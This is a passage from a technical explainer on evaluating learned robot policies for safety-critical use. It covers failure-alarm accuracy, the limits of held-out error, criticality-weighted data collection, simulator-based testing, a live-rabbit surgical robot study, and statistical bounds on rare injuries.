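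This isn't accurate enough to supervise a policy that rarely fails. Suppose 1% of rollouts fail, and the alarm detects 76% of failures and correctly ignores 76% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts it would catch about eight of the ten failures and raise about 238 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 32 would be real, so a supervisor could soon learn to ignore the alarms.

False alarms increase further when conditions change. On the real robots, Xu and colleagues started some runs with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, as a failure. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better. But those successes have to come from the learner, so on a hazardous system someone must supervise it while it may still fail. Collecting them on a substitute system is safer, although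 the false-alarm guarantee may not carry over to the real one.

The alarm may also come too late. In one simulated task it went off when a part slipped out of the gripper, and in another when two arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that point is useful if the robot can pick up what it dropped and try again. But if a surgical robot's alarm went off only as the scissors closed on the wrong duct, it would not prevent the injury.

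Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to give earlier warnings with fewer false alarms. Their system, FIPER, measures how unfamiliar the observations are. It also samples many possible next movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. The second measure allows for tasks with several good options, so movements that clearly pass an obstacle on either the left or the right don't count as scattered. FIPER raises an alarm only if both measures stay high for a short time. Across five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods it was compared with.

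Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If each signal catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successes, and their errors are independent, requiring both catches 81% of failures with 1% false alarms. Acting when either one fires catches 99%, with 19% false alarms. Near a patient or a live conductor, acting on either signal is better if stopping is safe and the supervisor can cope with the interruptions.

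Neither rule would catch a policy that is confident but wrong in a scene that looks familiar. The learner described earlier, which never had to tell the bile duct from the cystic duct, is an example.

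## Judging whether the data suffice: a surgical case in full

An alarm can miss a policy that is confidently wrong, so a team needs evidence about the policy before giving it control of anything that matters. The table lists five checks in the order a team would normally run them.

| Check | What the team does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Maps the recordings and finds the steps where small errors cause failure | A critical step has few recordings |
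| Label timing | Moves the equipment in a known pattern and measures each sensor's delay | The sensors are more than one policy step apart |
| Closed-loop test | Lets the learner control a substitute | The learner breaks a safety limit |
| Acceptance | Compares the results with thresholds set in advance | The learner misses any threshold |
| Staged handover | Gives the learner control gradually, with an expert ready to take over | A problem appears that earlier stages missed |

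### Error on held-out recordings

Many teams start with an easier test. They keep some recordings out of training and measure how far the learner's actions are from the demonstrator's on those recordings. In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues described earlier, this error fell while the learner's rollouts got worse.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) found a similar problem on a real robot arm. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket, then compared their held-out errors with the results of 930 rollouts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, and the arm never moved in 96% of the 110. The demonstrators had paused before starting, so a policy that never moved matched the recordings during those pauses. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success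 rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

The ranking was misleading partly because the policies' errors were measured over different numbers of future steps. But two policies measured over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, they succeeded in 71% and 73%.

An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. Carrying a bottle takes up most of a recording and can follow many paths, while gripping it is brief and has to be precise. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to mark critical moments such as grasping and insertion, and counted only the errors there. It also allowed for small differences in timing and for the way the robot smooths its actions. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61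 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that policies with lower error always succeeded more often. The measure worked less well when different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations.

Held-out error can correlate strongly with success overall and still fail to predict it in a particular comparison. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.98 between the two across models of different sizes trained on different numbers of demonstrations. In one comparison, however, error improved on 20 of 23 tasks while success fell on 15. A low held-out error therefore isn't a good reason to give a policy control, though the measure is useful for catching a broken training run or deciding when to stop training.

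### Where more demonstrations are needed

A map of the recordings can reveal gaps without moving the robot. Cowling located the balls in the camera images and measured how far each held-out ball was from the nearest training ball. The median distance was 19 mm with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200. The robot's success rate was lowest (22% of rollouts) at a test position 60 mm from the nearest ball in the smallest training set, and highest (45%) at one 9 mm away. With only ten test positions, this pattern could be a coincidence.

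Distance alone makes every gap look equally important. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure how much a small mistake matters in each state, which they call state criticality:

C(x) = max F(x, u + δ) − F(x, u)

Here u is the expert's action and F is the estimated chance of failing the task afterwards, with later success counting for slightly less. The maximum is over every error δ that changes each command by at most ε. If F is 5% after the expert's action and 65% after the worst such error, the criticality is 0.60. If the worst error raises F only to 6%, the criticality is 0.01.

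To estimate F, they freeze a trained learner and train a second policy, the adversary, to add small errors that make the task fail. In a simulated hammering task, criticality was highest while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything.

They also proved a bound for an idealised version of this measure. If the copying errors are small and the expert's action is better than any nearby alternative, the reward the learner loses is at most roughly

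1/((1 − γ)ε²) × average of [ C(x) · ‖π(x) − u‖² ]

where γ is the discount and the average is over the states the expert visits. A team can use the product in brackets to choose what to record next. Suppose a learner is typically 2 mm off when approaching tissue, where C is 0.05, and 1 mm off when aligning the scissors, where C is 0.60. The products are 0.2 and 0.6, so the alignment needs more demonstrations even though the learner's errors there are smaller.

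Ciftci and colleagues suggest using criticality to direct new recordings, but they tested it only on existing recordings. Giving critical states more weight in training raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Training on a quarter of the data, chosen by criticality, gave 54.0%, compared with 47.0% for a random quarter. On a real robot arm, the weighting raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape, over 25 rollouts for each figure. It did not help with inserting a peg, where the original policy was already fairly accurate in the critical states.

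The adversary has to cause failures in order to learn, and on the real arm it needed 50 rollouts for one task and 150 for the other. For hazardous work, the team should train it on a substitute. When the researchers rebuilt the cube task in a simulator, the scores peaked at the same moments as on the real robot. The team should also redefine F as the chance of entering the failure set, because a robot can complete its task and still injure the patient.

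### Letting the learner act on a substitute

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it sees next, so its errors can compound as they would on the real system. Ordinary simulators reproduce soft tissue poorly, so Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, trained a model that generates the video a surgical robot's camera would show after each action. The policy then chooses its next action based on the generated video.

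Six policies ran on four needle and thread tasks, both in the model and on the real robot. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.72, but the model overstated success by 14 percentage points on average. It sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. A version of the model trained without recordings of failures overstated success by 32.5 points, so failures recorded on a practice pad are useful for testing as well as for training.

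Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this kind of bias by repeating some of the simulated trials on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

where the second average uses only the paired trials. If the simulator gives 90% over 1,000 runs, but the real score is 12 points lower in the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 78%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval. It saved 20% to 25% of the real trials when simulated and real scores were moderately or strongly correlated, and none when the correlation was close to zero. A simulator can therefore help a team reject bad policies, but it cannot replace most of the real trials.

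### Recording a surgeon's own instruments

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, made most of these checks before a learned policy operated on live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes how they trained two robot arms to remove a rabbit's appendix through small openings. Hospitals usually keep only video of such operations, and the SurgiPose and SurgVIL methods described earlier estimated instrument positions from video with errors of 6 to 12 mm. The team instead measured the movements directly, with sensors on the surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments.

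Each instrument passes through a trocar, a tube in the abdominal wall. The trocar stops the instrument from shifting sideways where it enters the body, so the instrument can only tilt in two directions, roll about its own axis and slide in or out. A motion sensor on the shaft, outside the body, measures the angles. An optical sensor measures the distance r from the device to the trocar, and with a distance ℓ from the device to the tip, the insertion depth is

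d = ℓ − r

A magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. The surgeon holds the same instrument as usual, and the part that enters the patient doesn't change.

Two surgeons first recorded 533 episodes, totaling 74 minutes, on two rabbit cadavers in a training box. The team then recorded 1,003 episodes on four live rabbits and kept 849, totaling 135 minutes, after removing those with poor sensor data, missing labels or material that was not part of the operation.

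An animal has only one appendix, so the surgeons rehearsed the cut many times before dividing the tissue. In live rabbits, they pressed the pedal of the electrosurgical unit, which cuts with electric current, but left the current off until the last episode. This provided about 212 usable episodes per live animal. The sensors could also record routine surgery on patients without changing it much, but each operation would provide only one episode.

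### Correcting each sensor's delay

A recording is misleading if it combines an image from one moment with a depth from another. To measure the sensors' delays, the team had a robot arm move an instrument through a trocar in a known pattern and compared the readings with the arm's true position.

On the first version of the device, the angles arrived 24 to 26 ms late, the camera image 42 ms, the jaw opening 79 ms and the depth 349 ms. Smoothing software caused nearly all of the depth delay. The depth was about 325 ms behind the angles, or more than three of the policy's 100 ms steps. If the instrument moves inwards at 10 mm/s, the depth recorded alongside each angle is more than 3 mm too shallow. Shifting every sensor's readings by the same amount cannot fix this, but correcting each sensor for its own delay cut the depth error from 2.69 mm to 1.36 mm.

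The team then trained the same policy with and without the correction and ran each version 16 times in a simulator. The corrected version lifted the appendix without breaking the simulator's safety limit in 81% of runs, compared with 19% for the uncorrected version. Yet the uncorrected version had the lower held-out error, 0.138 against 0.148, presumably because its held-out recordings contained the same timing mistake as its training recordings.

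For the live animals, the team built a wireless version with a faster depth sensor, which cut the depth delay to about 60 ms.

### Comparing 31 designs in simulation

Yee and colleagues chose the policy's design in the same simulator, which they built from 3D images of a cadaver's organs. They tested each of 31 designs in 16 runs of 15 seconds. They counted a run as a violation if the instrument's shaft moved more than 10 mm from its pivot point at the trocar, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the box.

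Counting violations alone would favour a policy that does nothing. The team therefore chose the design that most often completed the full approach (lifting the appendix, reaching the cutting site and closing the jaws on the tissue) without a violation.

In one comparison, the team varied how much it retrained the network that processes the camera images. It started with a network trained on general images and retrained from zero to four of the final blocks of layers on the surgical recordings.

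| Blocks retrained | Held-out error | Violations | Full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| One | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The held-out error fell with every block, while violations rose from 6% to 69%. A team that chose the network with the lowest error would have picked the least safe of the five. A plausible explanation is that the more heavily retrained networks overfitted the recorded images and performed poorly on new ones.

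The design with one retrained block won, but its 81% is probably too high, because picking the best of 31 results favors lucky ones. Even if all 31 designs had a true violation rate of 20%, there would be a 59% chance that at least one had no violations in 16 runs. The winner therefore needed a fresh test, which the team ran on a rabbit cadaver with the real robot arms. In about 18 minutes of policy control there were no violations, and the shaft stayed within 0.23 mm of its pivot point. The simulator had overstated the danger for this policy, whereas the video model of Zbinden and colleagues overstated success, so a team cannot assume that a substitute for real trials will overstate the danger.

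The cadaver test also exposed a serious fault in the separate network meant to identify the phase of the operation from the video. The policy depends on this phase, which can be approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The network typically switched to cutting, the last phase, within about 11 seconds, so the team had the surgeon choose the phase in the live operations.

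### Acceptance thresholds and live-tissue data

The team trained the final policy from scratch on the live-rabbit recordings, keeping the last 5% out of training. Because the held-out error had proved misleading, the team set thresholds in advance for specific events and checked the policy against them on that last 5%.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the jaws when the surgeon did | Every time | Every time |
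| Rate of requesting current when it should not | At most 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Rate of failing to request current when it should | At most 0.30 | 0.032 |
| Gain of the left and right arms | At least 0.8 | 0.86 and 0.82 |

The policy also had to time the jaw movements correctly. Fixing the thresholds beforehand matters because a team that has seen a result of 0.06 can easily persuade itself that 0.06 is good enough. The limit on unwanted current is sensibly stricter than the limit on missed requests, since unwanted current can burn healthy tissue, while a missed request usually just delays the cut.

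These thresholds have a weakness. The last 5% is only about 42 episodes, and an average animal supplied 212, so the policy had probably trained on earlier episodes from the same rabbit. The test would then be weak evidence of how the policy performs on a new animal.

The team also tested whether starting from the cadaver-trained policy helped.

| Share of live recordings used | Error with cadaver pre-training | Error without |
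|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.221 | 1.413 |
| 50% | 1.176 | 1.173 |
| 100% | 1.157 | 1.173 |

All six policies met the thresholds, and pre-training made little difference once the team used at least half of the live recordings. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they did not test a cadaver-only policy on a live animal, and the comparison relies partly on the held-out error they had found misleading. With a quarter of the live data, pre-training closed about four-fifths of the gap to a policy trained on all of it. If closed-loop tests confirmed this, cadaver recordings could reduce the number of live animals a team needs.

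### Four live rabbits

On one day, the policy operated on four rabbits it had not seen before, with the electrosurgical unit switched on. In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position, handed over control and then pressed a key to select each phase. The surgeon could take over at any time, but the policy moved so quickly that it left little of the reaction time discussed earlier. Current could flow only if the policy's request was strong enough for two consecutive steps, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it.

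| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed under policy control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Largest error at the trocar | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |

In the fourth operation, the left arm's joints were in an awkward position at handover. The robot's controller stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, and the team found no visible abnormalities.

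The system was set to abort if the error at the trocar exceeded 5 mm, and the policy never came close. Every reading above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was controlling the robot remotely. This fits the earlier warning about experts using unfamiliar equipment, but it doesn't show that the policy is safer than a surgeon. The policy had control for only 66 seconds in total, and the people may have been making larger or more difficult movements. The trocar error measures only how far the instrument strays at the abdominal wall, so a policy could cut the wrong tissue and still have an error of zero.

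The starting check was also weaker than a real acceptance threshold. In two operations, two of the six measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations, and the surgeon handed over control anyway. Both operations went well, but a team working on patients should decide beforehand whether out-of-range measurements mean stopping.

The policy carried out the movements, but the surgeon had to choose the phase, including when to cut. During the live operations, the phase-recognition network matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about what random guessing among four phases would achieve. In the simulator, replacing the correct phase with the network's prediction had reduced full approaches from 81% to 25%.

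### How little a clean record proves

None of the three completed operations led to a known injury. If each operation has a probability p of causing one, the chance of n clean operations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general form:

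upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With n = 3, the bound is 63%.

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when keyhole surgery was spreading and some were reporting no complications.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
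|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that the injury rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 operations without an injury. At four operations a day, that is more than 20 years of work. If the team plans for the possibility of one injury, it needs about 47,000 operations.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials often share a setup or an operator, so their results may be correlated. In the Seoul operations, the cutting jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the policy was applying current. Treating these as 108 independent trials would give an upper bound of 2.7%, but they came from only three operations.

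It also assumes that the team would notice an injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a week of observation would reveal only half of all injuries, three operations with no observed injury are compatible with any injury rate, even 100%. After 30,000 such operations, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about 1 in 5,000.

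Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed for other questions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method for comparing two policies that stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches a confidence level set in advance. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods, partly because it can score partial progress. It helps a team choose the better policy, but it cannot show that a rare injury almost never happens.

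It is more practical to test the policy and its safeguards separately. Suppose the policy attempts no dangerous action in 300 independent tests on a substitute, and a safeguard stops the robot in all 300 tests in which the team deliberately triggers a dangerous action. Each failure rate is then below 1% with 95% confidence. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same operation is below 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. This takes 600 tests instead of 30,000.

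The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the policy, the safety filter and the surgeon watching the screen err independently. Blood on the camera could hide the bile duct and cause all three to err at once. The safeguard should therefore rely on different information from the policy, such as direct force measurements, and the team should include tests with poor camera images.
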